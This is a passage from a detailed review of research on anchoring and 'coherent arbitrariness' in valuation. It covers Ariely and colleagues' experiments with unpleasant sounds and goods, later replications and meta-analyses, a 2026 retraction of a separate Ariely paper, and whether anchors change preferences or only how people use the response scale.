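Experiment 5 tested imprinting most directly. Each of 44 MIT students heard three 30-second sounds that were about equally unpleasant: a steady high-pitched tone, a fluctuating one and white noise. Before pricing each sound, the students said whether they would hypothetically listen to it again for a certain amount. The amounts were 10, 50 and 90 cents, in that order, for one group and 90, 50 and 10 cents for the other.

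| Sound | Rising anchors: anchor and mean WTA | Falling anchors: anchor and mean WTA | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 → 33.5 cents | 90 → 72.8 cents | 39.3 |
| Second | 50 → 43.5 | 50 → 63.2 | 19.7 |
| Third | 90 → 45.3 | 10 → 63.1 | 17.8 |

By the third sound, the first anchor and the latest one would push students' prices in opposite directions. Students who had started with a low anchor and had just considered 90 cents asked for 45.3 cents, while those who had started with a high anchor and had just considered 10 cents asked for 63.1. The first anchor therefore had the larger effect, although it had come with a different sound. With so few students, the size of the 17.8-cent gap is uncertain, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 33 cents.

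This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people treat anchors as information. Suppose students took each number as a hint about what a reasonable person would charge. If the hints applied to annoying sounds in general, students should have combined them regardless of order. Both groups had seen 10, 50 and 90 cents by the end, so their last prices should have been about equal. If each hint applied only to the sound it came with, the group that had just seen 90 cents should have asked for more than the other group, but it asked for less.

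Students could still have taken the first number as a hint about what to charge, then ignored the later ones once they noticed that the experimenter was varying the amount. Experiment 3 makes this less plausible, because students had little reason to take their own social security numbers as a hint. A later online experiment, *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness* (2023), varied how much participants learned about how the anchor was generated. Participants who knew more were predicted to follow the anchor less, because they had less reason to think it was informative, but they followed it more.

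The students' yes and no answers changed as well. For the first sound, 55 percent accepted 10 cents and 73 percent accepted 90 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the third sound, the figures were 41 and 82 percent. Ariely and colleagues take this to mean that students had no firm price at the start and had formed one by the end.

Some of those answers are hard to reconcile with the prices that followed. The percentages fit groups of 22, so nine students with falling anchors accepted 10 cents for the third sound. If all nine had then asked for 10 cents or less, the other 13 would have had to ask for about a dollar on average to produce a mean of 63.1 cents. More likely, several students said yes to 10 cents and then demanded more. That is a problem for the range account, in which the yes or no sets a precedent that the price must be consistent with.

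### How firmly the first valuation holds

The 2003 paper defines imprinting as leaving valuations "largely invariant" after the first decision, but in Experiment 5 half of the original gap between the groups' prices had gone by the second sound, when both groups moved towards the shared anchor of 50 cents. They may have moved because of that anchor, or because a price for one noise carries over only partly to another. A group that saw only the first anchor would have helped to separate these explanations. The third anchor had almost no effect. The groups saw numbers 80 cents apart, but the gap between their prices shrank by only 2 cents.

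The first round also combined a number, a yes-or-no answer and a stated price, any of which could have become the precedent. Yoon and Fong (2019), in *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, separated the stated price from the other two, using household products such as an electric kettle and a vacuum cleaner. In an online study that 628 people completed, everyone said whether they would buy each product at a random price, but only half then stated their WTP. A week later, the random price influenced both halves about equally. An anchor can therefore last without people having stated a price, so loyalty to a price they stated earlier can't be the full explanation.

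The same study also bears on a question that the classroom experiment left open. Some participants saw one random price before all six products, and others saw a new one before each product. If the first valuation had guided the rest, the later random prices should have had less influence, but they did not. WTP stated immediately afterwards rose by about 35 cents per extra dollar in the anchor when every product had its own, and by 27 cents when all six shared one, a difference that could be due to chance. With a varied set of products, each anchor therefore seems to work mainly on the product it comes with. This fits the suspicion in the 2003 paper that precedents are narrow, and makes it more likely that the digits affected each classroom price separately.

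Later anchors can affect prices even when the noises are similar. Ma, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Anchors as Semantic Primes in Value Construction*, based a laboratory study on the sound experiments and analysed 19 students at Zhejiang University. Each student priced ten noises without an anchor, then completed 90 trials, each with a new number that the students believed came from a kind of spinning wheel. They still asked for more after high numbers than after low ones. On a strict reading of imprinting, their prices should have settled long before. However, the students were pricing the noise at four times the volume of the sample, so they faced an uncertainty that the MIT students did not.

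Over longer periods, the effect partly fades. In another of Yoon and Fong's experiments, 150 students priced six products after seeing a random price between 0 and 99 dollars. Each extra dollar in that price raised WTP by 24 cents at first and by 12 cents when the students came back four or eight weeks later. Most of the decline happened in the first week. The shifted preferences in Simon and colleagues' experiments did not last nearly as long.

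A third experiment included a comparison group who never saw an anchor, to show which anchors had a lasting effect. At first, people with low anchors offered 18 dollars less than the comparison group, and people with high anchors offered 5 dollars more. A week later, the low-anchor group was still 13 dollars below the comparison group, but the high-anchor group no longer differed from it.

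## Attempts to repeat the experiments

The original experiments had between 44 and 132 participants each. Samples of this size can badly overestimate an effect, so repeating the experiments is an important check. Some researchers who used the same procedures found almost no effect, while others found one that was smaller than the original but still large enough to matter.

### Four experiments at UCLA

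Fudenberg and colleagues ran four laboratory experiments at UCLA between 2008 and 2011. They kept the two questions about each item, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure and the real stakes, but their participants were mostly undergraduates recruited by email rather than an MBA class. They could not use wine because many participants were under 21, and they replaced the trackball, which few students still recognized, with a cordless mouse. Some students in a pilot had worried about the privacy of their social security numbers, so in the main experiments each student instead pressed a key to have Excel generate a number between 0 and 99.

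The first experiment measured WTA. The 79 students included in the analysis imagined that they owned six goods and stated the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The correlation between the random number and the price ranged from −.108 for the mouse to .207 for a financial calculator, and only the calculator's was statistically significant. Students with numbers of 80 or more asked about three times as much for the calculator as students with numbers below 20. For the other five goods, the ratio was between 1.1 and 1.4. Fudenberg and colleagues noted that all six ratios were above 1 and concluded that a small effect probably exists. But all six ratios came from the same 27 students, so a few who ask high prices for everything could have raised all six.

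The second experiment measured WTP, as the original had, with 78 students. For four of the goods, the correlations were between −.080 and −.013. The correlations listed for the other two goods are identical to those in the WTA table, which looks like a copying error. For five of the six goods, students with the highest numbers offered less than students with the lowest.

In the first two experiments, the researchers explained to participants why it was in their interest to state their true value, because Prelec had taught his class the procedure before the original experiment. In the third, they left out the explanation and again measured WTA, with 79 students. The correlations ran from .001 to .202. Across the three experiments, two of the 18 correlations were significant, and chance would produce about one.

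The fourth experiment replaced the goods with lotteries, such as an even chance of winning 100 dollars or nothing. The correlations for 108 students ran from −.076 to .082. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that anchoring disappears when people are familiar with what they are pricing. These lotteries also have an obvious price, since half of 100 dollars is 50, and the students asked for 47 on average. An earlier study by Chapman and Johnson found a correlation of .45 with a lottery whose value is much harder to work out, a 17 percent chance of 287 dollars and an 83 percent chance of 18.50. The UCLA instructions also described how students could find their minimum, by starting at 100 dollars and going down in steps of five. This shared starting point may have weakened the influence of each student's own number.

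With 78 people, a correlation of −.04 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −.26 to .18. The result is consistent with a small positive effect, but not with one as large as .319, the weakest correlation in the original class.

### No evidence of an effect and evidence of no effect

In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated Experiment 2, in which people priced an unpleasant sound after considering 10 cents, 50 cents or no amount. People who had considered 50 cents asked for 28.57 percent more than people who had considered 10 cents, compared with 50 percent more in the original experiment. The new result had a *p* value of .253, meaning that if the anchor had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in four. Maniadis and his co-authors called this a failure to replicate.

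Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson replied to an advance version of the paper in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013), a post on their blog Data Colada. They objected that a result can be compatible with both no effect and a large one. To claim that an effect is absent or trivial, researchers need a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude every effect large enough to matter. A high *p* value is not enough, because a small or noisy experiment will usually produce one whether or not the effect exists.

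Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. It was .94 in the original experiment and .26 in the repeat, with a confidence interval for the repeat that extended up to .64. An effect of .64 would be sizable by the usual conventions in psychology.

The interval stops well short of .94, however, so the new experiment counts against an effect as large as the original estimate when the effect is measured in standard deviations, but not when it is measured as a percentage. In the original experiment, a gap of 50 percent corresponded to .94 standard deviations, so the standard deviation was about half the average price in the low-anchor group. In the repetition, the standard deviation was slightly larger than the low-anchor group's average price. An effect of .64 standard deviations would therefore be a gap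 of about 70 percent, larger than the original 50 percent. The disagreement over whether the result contradicts the original thus depends partly on which unit is used.

Prices in the new experiment were also very low. Nearly half were 10 cents or less, while the low-anchor group in the original had asked for about 40 cents on average. A floor effect occurs when answers are so close to the lowest possible value that they have little room to fall. Someone who would listen for 3 cents cannot lower her price by 10 cents. Rounding can also hide differences. If a high anchor doubled a price from 3 cents to 6, both answers might still appear as 5.

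Simonsohn and colleagues tried to correct for the floor effect by comparing the anchor's effect with that of the sound's duration. Both effects were smaller in cents than in the original experiment, but the ratio between them was about the same. The comparison is reasonable if the floor shrinks both effects by the same proportion, which is not guaranteed.

They also checked whether Ariely and colleagues might have reported only the studies that worked. If an effect is zero and researchers publish only significant results, the published *p* values should be spread evenly between 0 and .05. A real effect makes very small values more common. Four of the five main results in the 2003 paper had *p* values below .01 and the fifth had one below .02, so selective reporting is an unlikely explanation.

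The experiments with annoying sounds still have little independent support. Tufano found that an anchor had no effect on how much people asked to be paid to drink a bad-tasting liquid, another simple unpleasant experience.

### Looking for the difference that matters

The classroom experiment has replicated better. Bergman and colleagues repeated it in 2010 with 116 Swedish undergraduates, who used digits from their social security numbers to price wines, chocolates, a design book and a radio transmitter. The digits had a significant effect on the prices of five of the six items.

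Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tried to find out why the Swedish experiment worked and the UCLA one did not. The likely explanations were the source of the number and the setting. In their first experiment, 116 students priced six goods, including a keyboard, a mouse, and vouchers for a normal and a fancy dinner. The number came from either a student's social security digits or a card drawn from a deck numbered 0 to 99, and the setting was either a marketing class or a laboratory session that students had signed up for online.

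Overall, willingness to pay rose by 19 cents for each extra dollar in the anchor (confidence interval 12 to 26 cents). Neither the source of the number nor the setting made a significant difference, but the intervals are wide enough to allow fairly large differences. Among students who drew cards, the increase was about 21 cents, so the effect does not require social security numbers. The increase was largest, about 26 cents, for random numbers in a laboratory, the combination closest to the UCLA experiments, but that group had only 28 students.

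In a second experiment, students in one section of a marketing course were told they were doing a class activity, and those in another were told they were taking part in an experiment. A higher anchor again raised prices, by about 23 cents for each extra dollar, with no clear difference between the sections.

The third experiment used the laboratory procedure with random numbers again, but gave each student a different anchor for each product. For a vacuum cleaner, the card might show 10, 25 or 63 dollars. Valuations rose by an average of 26 cents per dollar of anchor, with an interval from 19 to 33. About half the students first wrote down what they had paid for similar things. If people follow an anchor because they have no other price in mind, this reminder should have weakened the effect, but it made no significant difference. The experiment had about 194 students, so it is much better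 evidence than the group of 28 that the UCLA procedure can produce an effect.

The data partly supported one explanation, that an anchor can separate two groups only if it falls where people's prices differ. Someone who would pay 5 dollars for chocolates will refuse them at 25 and at 75, and neither number seems a plausible price. For the chocolates in the first experiment, 25 and 75 dollars were at the 91st and 99th percentiles of willingness to pay, while for the keyboard they were at the 24th and 91st. Yoon and colleagues pooled the data from several experiments and found stronger anchoring for goods with a wider gap between the two percentiles. The gaps were narrowest at UCLA, where students offered less than 5 dollars on average for the chocolates.

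The UCLA students offered about 31 dollars for the keyboard, so a number between 0 and 99 could easily have moved their offers up or down. Yet the average offer was 30.70 dollars in the group with the lowest numbers and 28.31 dollars in the group with the highest. In the pooled data, the UCLA effect was significantly smaller than the effect in each of the other experiments. Something other than chance seems to explain the difference, but nobody has identified it.

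### What lasts after a week

About half of the effect that Yoon and Fong found remained weeks later. This may be because people remember the anchor and use it again when they return. At the end of the study that followed 150 students, 41 correctly recalled the random price from the first session and 105 did not. The lasting effect did not differ significantly between these two groups. The number that students had drawn also still predicted their prices when the analysis controlled for the number they thought they had drawn.

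In an online experiment, real money did not weaken the effect either. Some participants knew that a few of them would have to carry out a purchase, while others answered hypothetical questions. Anchoring was about equally strong in both groups, immediately and a week later. However, each participant in the first group had only a 3 percent chance of having to act on an answer, so the incentive to think carefully was weak.

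Another result fits poorly with the range account. Some people contradicted themselves by accepting a product at the random price and then stating a lower maximum, or by refusing it and then offering more. If the effect came from keeping prices consistent with the first answer, these people should have followed the anchor less, but they followed it more in their immediate prices. The comparison is imperfect because an absurdly high price is easy to refuse consistently and may have little influence on anyone.

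### Does it matter whether people know the number is random?

In the Amsterdam wine experiment, the anchor had no effect before trading began. In the published version, *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) attribute this partly to how they produced the anchor. Each of the 316 participants rolled a ten-sided die twice while an experimenter watched, then said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at the resulting price. A six and a four, for example, gave 6.40 euros. Because participants rolled the number themselves, they had little reason to suspect that it contained a hint about the wine.

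This null result is far more precise than the one for the sounds. Participants with anchors in the upper half asked for 6.07 euros on average, and those with anchors in the lower half asked for 5.79. WTA rose by about 2 cents per extra euro in the anchor, with a confidence interval from −10 to 14 cents. Yoon and colleagues found increases of 19 to 26 cents for other goods, which lie above this interval. The range of the anchors cannot explain the null result, because the anchors ran from 0 to 9.90 euros and the typical price fell in the middle.

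Ioannidis and colleagues then combined the results of 19 studies with real stakes. On average, anchors had no effect when participants clearly knew that the anchors were random, and a sizable effect otherwise. The researchers conclude that people follow anchors because they mistake them for information. In one of Chapman and Johnson's experiments, about a third of participants did say that their social security digits were informative.

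All the anchors that Ioannidis and colleagues classify as clearly random come from two research groups, in Amsterdam and at UCLA. They count the numbers generated in Excel at UCLA as transparently random, but place the cards that students drew for Yoon and colleagues among the questionable anchors, because the instructions did not rule out a connection with the true price. It is hard to see why a student would take a card she had drawn herself as a hint about the price, but not a number from a spreadsheet. If the cards had counted as random, the results for random anchors would no longer have been uniformly null.

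They also found that questionable anchors had a stronger effect than openly informative ones, such as a suggested donation. This is hard to explain if people follow a number because they think it is informative, since a number that really is informative should then affect them at least as much. In the 2023 online experiment, participants who knew more about the anchor's origin also followed it more closely. The Amsterdam result is good evidence that a random number need not affect the value people put on a bottle of wine, but weaker evidence about why the same procedure gives different results elsewhere.

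### Pooled estimates

The table compares the main repetitions with the classroom experiment, using figures that Ioannidis and colleagues compiled. The ratio is the average price among the half of participants with higher anchors divided by the average among the half with lower anchors. Hedges' *g* is a version of Cohen's *d* that corrects for small samples.

| Study | What people priced | Participants | Ratio | Hedges' *g* |
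|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues, classroom | Goods (WTP) | 55 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| Bergman and colleagues | Goods (WTP) | 116 | 1.43 | 0.79 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Goods (WTP) | 78 | 0.99 | about 0 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Goods (WTA), two experiments | 79 each | 1.00 | about 0 |
| Maniadis and colleagues | Unpleasant sound (WTA) | 116 | 1.29 | 0.22 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Goods (WTP), three experiments | 117 on average | 1.30 | 0.62 |
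| Yoon and Fong | Goods (WTP), four experiments | 215 on average | 1.33 | 0.58 |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | Wine (WTA) | 316 | 1.05 | 0.09 |

The results cluster by research group. The seven experiments by Yoon, Fong and Dimoka agree with one another in direction, as do those at UCLA. Maniadis co-wrote both the UCLA paper and the paper that repeated the sound experiment. A pooled average hides this clustering and depends on how many experiments each group ran.

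Yoon and colleagues calculated an average correlation of .27 for 30 items in five studies of willingness to pay, including the original. The six correlations in the original class average .39. If the five studies count about equally, leaving out the original would lower the average to about .24. A correlation of .24 accounts for roughly 6 percent of the variation in prices, compared with 15 percent for a correlation of .39.

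Estimates for anchoring in general are larger. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results, many of them from factual questions, and finds a *g* of .825 for high against low anchors, with an interval from .765 to .884. The effect remains large after correcting for publication bias. But about 94 percent of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies, so the average is a poor predictor of any particular result. Effects tend to be smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number and when participants have money at stake. The classroom experiment had both features, so the average of .825 is of little use for predicting the result of a repeat.

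The effect of paying participants is uncertain because studies that pay may also differ from other studies in their questions and subjects. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the same work, adds a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people that varied several conditions directly. Incentives made no difference in that experiment. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a separate account of the experiment, reports stronger effects for more extreme anchors and for people who had to keep something else in mind.

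### Did the order survive?

Most of these experiments tested only whether an anchor shifts the level of prices, and some could not test whether prices were orderly. In Amsterdam, for example, participants priced only one bottle of wine. Maniadis and his co-authors could test order because they used sounds of three lengths, and participants put higher prices on longer sounds. In the three UCLA experiments with goods, all 15 groups of students priced the keyboard higher on average than the mouse. The anchor hardly changed the level of these prices, so the results show orderly prices without the arbitrariness.

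The best independent evidence for both parts together comes from the two dinners in Yoon and colleagues' first experiment. They report average willingness to pay for five groups, and the differences and ratios can be calculated from those averages.

| Anchor | Fancy dinner | Normal dinner | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 27.62 dollars | 20.06 dollars | 7.56 | 1.38 |
| 20–39 | 42.27 | 28.04 | 14.23 | 1.51 |
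| 41–65 | 43.13 | 30.87 | 12.26 | 1.40 |
| 66–78 | 51.87 | 36.74 | 15.13 | 1.41 |
| 79–99 | 51.35 | 35.52 | 15.83 | 1.45 |

Every group valued the fancy dinner more. The difference doubled from the lowest anchors to the highest while the ratio barely changed, so the shift again looks more multiplicative than additive. Every group in the second experiment also valued the fancy dinner more, but neither the differences nor the ratios followed a clear trend.

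The order of items from different categories was again less stable. The group with the lowest anchors valued the keyboard more than the fancy dinner (36.66 against 27.62 dollars), while the group with the highest anchors valued it slightly less than the dinner (48.48 against 51.35). In the original class, pairs such as the book and the rare wine also switched order. But as in that class, students priced everything on one form after seeing one number, so the table supports the pattern but not the imprinting hypothesis.

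### The record on data integrity

On September 2, 2026, *Psychological Science* retracted a different paper by Ariely, a 2002 study of deadlines and procrastination with Klaus Wertenbroch. It reported that people do better with evenly spaced deadlines than with deadlines they set themselves or a single final one. In July 2026 the journal published an attempt by Kyle Hyndman and Alberto Bisin to repeat one of the study's experiments. They did not reproduce the result. According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026), Wertenbroch requested the retraction on July 23, after seeing an analysis of the original data.

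Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write the blog Data Colada and had defended the sound experiment in 2013, published that analysis in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026). They examined files that Hyndman had received from Ariely's email address in 2006, which covered a proofreading experiment with 60 participants. In the group with a single final deadline, 18 of the 20 participants had corrected exactly as many errors in each of three texts as another participant. People who did well on one text were hardly more likely to do well on the next, although in the repetition these scores were closely related. Only 11.7 percent of participants' estimates of their working time were round numbers, compared with 85 percent in the repetition. They concluded that someone had "severely tampered with or fabricated" the data. They believe that Wertenbroch never had access to the data.

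Ariely did not answer their emails. In 2024 he had refused Hyndman and Bisin permission to publish an analysis of the files, arguing among other things that these might not be the actual data. In a statement on August 7, 2026, he acknowledged "serious anomalies", wrote that he could not resolve the questions about them from his records or memory, and said he would cooperate with the journal. In a video on August 31 he said that the data "cannot be trusted" and that he was not sure how this had happened.

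Retraction Watch lists three other papers by Ariely that journals have retracted or flagged. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted a 2012 paper on dishonesty, which he wrote with Francesca Gino and others, over concerns that someone had fabricated data. The other two, from 2004 and 2008, carry expressions of concern, one about its statistics and the other about whether its results can be replicated. The 2003 paper on coherent arbitrariness is not on the list, and the analysis of the deadline files does not concern its data. Prelec shared the data from the classroom experiment with Fudenberg and colleagues, and Yoon and colleagues included those data in their pooled analysis.

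Problems in one paper do not establish anything about another with different data and partly different authors. Experiments with new participants in another laboratory do not depend on the original records, so readers can decide how far to believe in anchored prices without settling whether those records are sound. The new experiments would be the better guide even if nobody had questioned Ariely's work. The original class was small, and a striking first result is more likely than a modest one to attract attention, so the original estimates were probably too high. For ordinary goods, the independent experiments support a smaller and less dependable effect than the threefold differences of 2003.

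These groups did not closely test some other claims from the 2003 paper. None of them repeated the experiment in which the order of the sounds changed their prices, the auction in which separate groups of bidders settled on different prices, or the experiment in which a first anchor had more influence than two later ones.

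## Whether an anchor changes the preference or only the price

In Experiment 2, people who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents to hear the noise, and people who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. On the preference reading, an anchor changes how much people value the thing itself, so the noise bothered the high-anchor group more. On the scale account, an anchor changes only how people use the response scale, in this case dollars. The noise bothered both groups equally, but 40 cents seemed a small sum to people who had just been thinking about 50.

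In the notation used earlier, a stated price is *g*ₐ(*f*(*x*)), where *f*(*x*) is the item's value to the person and *g*ₐ converts that value into dollars. In the scale account, the anchor affects only *g*ₐ, whereas in the preference reading it affects *f*, so the item's value to the person would depend on the anchor.

A price reflects both steps, so prices alone cannot show which one the anchor changed. Tasks without prices can help, such as choosing between hearing the noise and having a finger squeezed. If the anchor made the noise seem worse, people should choose the squeeze more often. If it changed only how much a dollar seems to be worth, their choices should stay the same.

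### Ranking the noise and choosing the vise

Ariely and colleagues added a task of this kind to Experiment 3, in which students turned three digits of their social security numbers into a price for 300 seconds of noise. At the end, the 90 students ranked 11 events by how annoying they were. The noise came second, with a mean rank of 5.1, between missing a bus by a few seconds (4.3) and finding that a carton of milk was spoiled (5.2). Running out of toothpaste at night came last (8.1).

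The correlation between a student's anchor and the rank she gave the noise was −.096 (*p* = .37). The order in which students priced the three durations strongly affected their prices but had no detectable effect on the rank. Ariely and colleagues regard this as some evidence that the anchor changed the price students put on the noise but not how they compared it with other experiences.

But the direction of the correlation may not support them. In their table of mean ranks, low numbers mark the most annoying events. If they coded individual ranks the same way, students with higher anchors ranked the noise as slightly more annoying, as the preference reading predicts. The correlation's 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −.30 to .11. For comparison, the correlation between having an anchor in the upper half and asking for more money was about .49. The data therefore count against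 an effect on annoyance as strong as the effect on price, but not against a moderate one.

Ranks are also a blunt measure, because where a student places the noise depends on how much she minds the other events, such as blood tests and spoiled milk. Six of the 11 events had mean ranks between 5.1 and 6.0, close to the mean of 6 that random ranking would give every event. When students disagree this much about the other events, a real change in how annoying they find the noise may hardly affect its rank.

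In Experiment 5, each of the 44 students priced three sounds and then put a finger in a vise. The experimenter tightened it until the student began to feel pain, then closed it by another millimetre. The student heard the first sound again, answered the first anchor question again, and said whether she would rather have 30 seconds of the sound or of the vise. Among students who had started with 10 cents, 72 percent chose the sound, compared with 64 percent of those who had started with 90 cents (*p* = .52).

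In groups of 22, those percentages mean 16 students and 14. The difference is again in the direction the preference reading predicts, with a confidence interval from −18 to 36 percentage points. The true difference would have to be roughly 40 points for an experiment of this size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. It is also unclear how large a difference the preference reading predicts. The students' first prices had differed by a factor of 2.2, and in Experiment 2 people asked for 2.3 times as much money when the noise lasted six times as long. If the anchor had made the noise that much worse, it should have shifted the choice about as much as a far longer noise would, but nobody measured how many students would have switched to the vise to avoid a longer noise.

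Both results fit Ariely and colleagues' suspicion that people keep their valuations consistent only among similar things, but people could then contradict themselves. Suppose a student would accept the vise for 50 cents but, after a high anchor, wants 60 cents for the noise. If someone offers her 50 cents for either one, she will accept the vise and refuse the noise, even though she minds the noise less.

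The contradiction disappears if the anchor also raises her price for the vise, as it should if it changes how she prices discomforts in general. It also disappears if she now minds the noise more than the vise, which would be a change of preference. Asking students to price the vise too would have helped separate the three possibilities, but the experiment did not include that question.

### Trading noise for vinegar

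Experiment 6 used no prices. Fifty-nine people on the Berkeley campus tasted a mixture of equal parts Gatorade and vinegar and heard a sample of the noise. Half said whether they would hypothetically prefer a medium drink of the mixture or one minute of the noise. The other half compared the same drink with three minutes of the noise.

They then considered drinks of one, two and four ounces. For each drink they went down a list of durations, from 10 seconds to eight minutes, and marked whether they preferred the drink or that much noise. The experimenter picked one line at random and carried out the choice marked on it.

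To avoid the drink, people with the one-minute anchor would listen to the noise for up to 82 seconds on average, and people with the three-minute anchor for up to 162 seconds. Both groups accepted more noise to avoid a larger drink. As in the pricing experiments, an irrelevant number changed the size of the answers, here nearly doubling them, but not their order.

The result was partly a reply to the comparison between prices and loudness ratings. Listeners rating loudness choose their own units unless the experimenter provides a modulus, which is a reference tone assigned a fixed number such as 100.

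An anchor might act like a modulus by suggesting what size of number to use. It would then multiply all of a person's prices by the same factor. This roughly fits the prices for the keyboard and trackball, the two restaurant dinners and the noises in Experiment 2, but not the auction, where the ratios between prices changed.

There is good evidence that dollar answers can behave like this in at least one setting. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) describes a study in which 899 people eligible for jury service judged 28 invented cases of companies whose products had harmed someone. Some rated how outrageous the company's behavior was, some rated how severely it should be punished, and others set punitive damages in dollars. The three measures ranked the cases similarly. The dollar ranking correlated .80 with the outrage ranking and .92 with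 the punishment ranking.

In a related experiment, the size of the company had a large effect on the damages but none on people's outrage or how severely they wanted to punish the company. Punishing a large company as severely as a small one took a different amount of money. But company size, unlike a social security number, is a good reason to change the amount. Kahneman and colleagues also limit their evidence to hypothetical questions about public issues and leave open whether people treat purchases with real money the same way.

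Ariely and colleagues point out that seconds and ounces, unlike points of loudness, are well-defined units. Participants in Experiment 6 therefore didn't need to invent a unit, but the anchor still affected them. This is good evidence against the claim that coherent arbitrariness appears only when people can choose their own unit.

It is less effective against the idea that an anchor changes how large a familiar unit seems. Few people know what 140 seconds of a scream feels like, and someone who has just thought about three minutes may think 140 seconds is short. The durations also appeared in a long ascending list, so participants mainly had to decide where to switch from noise to drink, which is similar to naming a number.

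Still, the choice on each line could have consequences, since someone who chose 150 seconds of noise over the drink might have had to listen to it. If the anchor worked by making that duration seem short, it also changed what she was willing to endure. A cleaner test would let people hear the full sound without telling them how long it lasts, then offer a single choice between hearing it again and taking the drink.

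### The scale account

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon set out the scale account in 2012 and applied it even to units such as pounds, calories and metres. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, illustrates it with the Eiffel Tower. After people consider whether the tower is taller than 800 metres, smaller numbers seem low to them, so they give a higher number for the height they have in mind, even though their idea of the tower has not changed.

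Other theories describe a search for an answer. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) names effortful adjustment as the other leading explanation. According to this theory, people move away from the anchor step by step and stop at the first number that seems plausible. The scale account doesn't require such a search, nor does it require the anchor to concern the thing people are estimating.

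*Anchoring in sequential judgments* (Frederick and Mochon, 2013) explored when this happens. Bahník summarizes one of the experiments, in which people estimated the price of a camera. Some had first compared the camera's price with a number, while others had compared the price of a GPS device with the same number. The number influenced the camera estimates about equally in both groups. This is hard to explain if an anchor works by making people think about the camera in a particular way, because those who started with the GPS device did not yet know they would be asked about a camera.

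Estimating a raccoon's weight influenced people's later estimates of a giraffe's weight, but estimating a tricycle's weight did not. Comparing the target with another object, without a number, also had no effect. If dollars work like pounds, an anchored price for one noise should affect the prices of other noises more than it affects the price of a bottle of wine. Ariely and colleagues' idea of narrow precedents leads to the same expectation, so finding this pattern would not show which explanation is right.

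If an anchor changes how someone uses pounds, she describes the same belief about a giraffe's weight with a different number. But when payments are real, a participant who thinks 40 cents is too little because she has just considered 50 will turn down 40 cents. As a result, the high-anchor group in Experiment 2 went home with less money than the low-anchor group. The scale account can explain this without supposing that the noise bothered the high-anchor group more. Even on that account, though, the difference is not only in wording, because the anchor changed which trades people accepted.

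### Anchors that outlast other numbers

A distortion of the scale should be temporary. If considering 800 metres makes 300 seem low, considering 20 metres a moment later should make it seem high again. Bahník tested this prediction with 512 people in Prague in 2019. A display like a slot machine produced a random number from 1 to 1,000, and participants said whether an object such as the Eiffel Tower or a football field was larger or smaller than that many metres. After doing this for 13 objects, each with a new number, they estimated the size of each object in the same order. Twelve other questions in metres came between each anchor and its estimate.

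The original anchors still had a strong effect. Estimates were about 234 metres higher for the highest anchor than for the lowest (confidence interval 173 to 294). On the scale account, the number a participant had used most recently should have mattered most, but its influence was small. When the preceding estimate was 1,000 metres higher, the next was only about 35 metres higher (confidence interval 2 to 68).

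The scale account can be defended in two ways. Participants may have remembered each anchor when they made the estimate, so that it distorted the scale a second time. They may also have treated the height of a tower and the length of a bridge as separate scales. Bahník accepts that distortion could still explain effects such as the one between raccoon and giraffe. But he cites, for example, *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* (2016), by Harris and Speekenbrink, as evidence that an anchor can sometimes influence an answer on a different scale, which limits the account further.

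Bahník asked about sizes rather than prices because he suspected prices might work differently. People may construct a value for a product while they answer the anchor question and recall it later. The closest evidence on prices is the lasting effect that Yoon and Fong found. They argue that a distorted scale should return to normal as the anchor fades from mind. Giving each product its own anchor, which put other dollar amounts in between, did not significantly weaken the effect after a week.

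Part of the effect did fade, so Yoon and Fong suggest that a price given immediately may reflect both a short-lived distortion of the response and a lasting change in valuation. Both readings would then be partly right. But this lasting change need not be a change in preference. Someone may remember that she considered a kettle worth about 30 dollars without wanting it any more than she otherwise would.

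If an anchor changes the preference itself, there must be some way for a number to change how a person sees the item. Chapman and Johnson proposed in 1999 that an anchor brings to mind the features of an item that fit the anchor and makes other features harder to think of. A high price for a noise might draw attention to how shrill it is, and a low price to how soon it will be over. The anchor would then affect how people judge the noise even when they do not have to name a price.

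Ma and colleagues looked for signs of this in the brain activity of 19 students, who saw a new random number before each noise. The students asked for 14.18 yuan on average after high numbers and 10.58 after low ones. High numbers also produced larger electrical responses of two kinds that earlier studies had linked to expecting something unpleasant. Theta waves (4 to 8 cycles per second) also increased more during the first third of a second of the noise when the number had been high. Ma and colleagues conclude that the noise felt worse after high numbers.

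The evidence for this conclusion is indirect. The theta difference was barely significant (*p* = .046), and theta waves accompany arousal and attention as well as displeasure. A high number may be more exciting because it suggests more money. Asking the students to rate how annoying each noise was, after high and low numbers, would have tested the claim more directly.

### Paying for poetry or being paid to listen

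In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely and colleagues asked whether an irrelevant question could determine not only how much people would pay for an experience, but whether they would pay for it or want to be paid. The title refers to the scene in Mark Twain's novel in which Tom gets his friends to pay for the chance to whitewash a fence.

The experience in their first experiment was a 15-minute reading by Ariely from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass*. The participants were 146 Berkeley students whom he taught. Of them, 75 said whether they would hypothetically pay 2 dollars to attend, and the other 71 said whether they would attend in return for 2 dollars. All of them then learned that the reading would be free, and they could ask for an email with the time and place.

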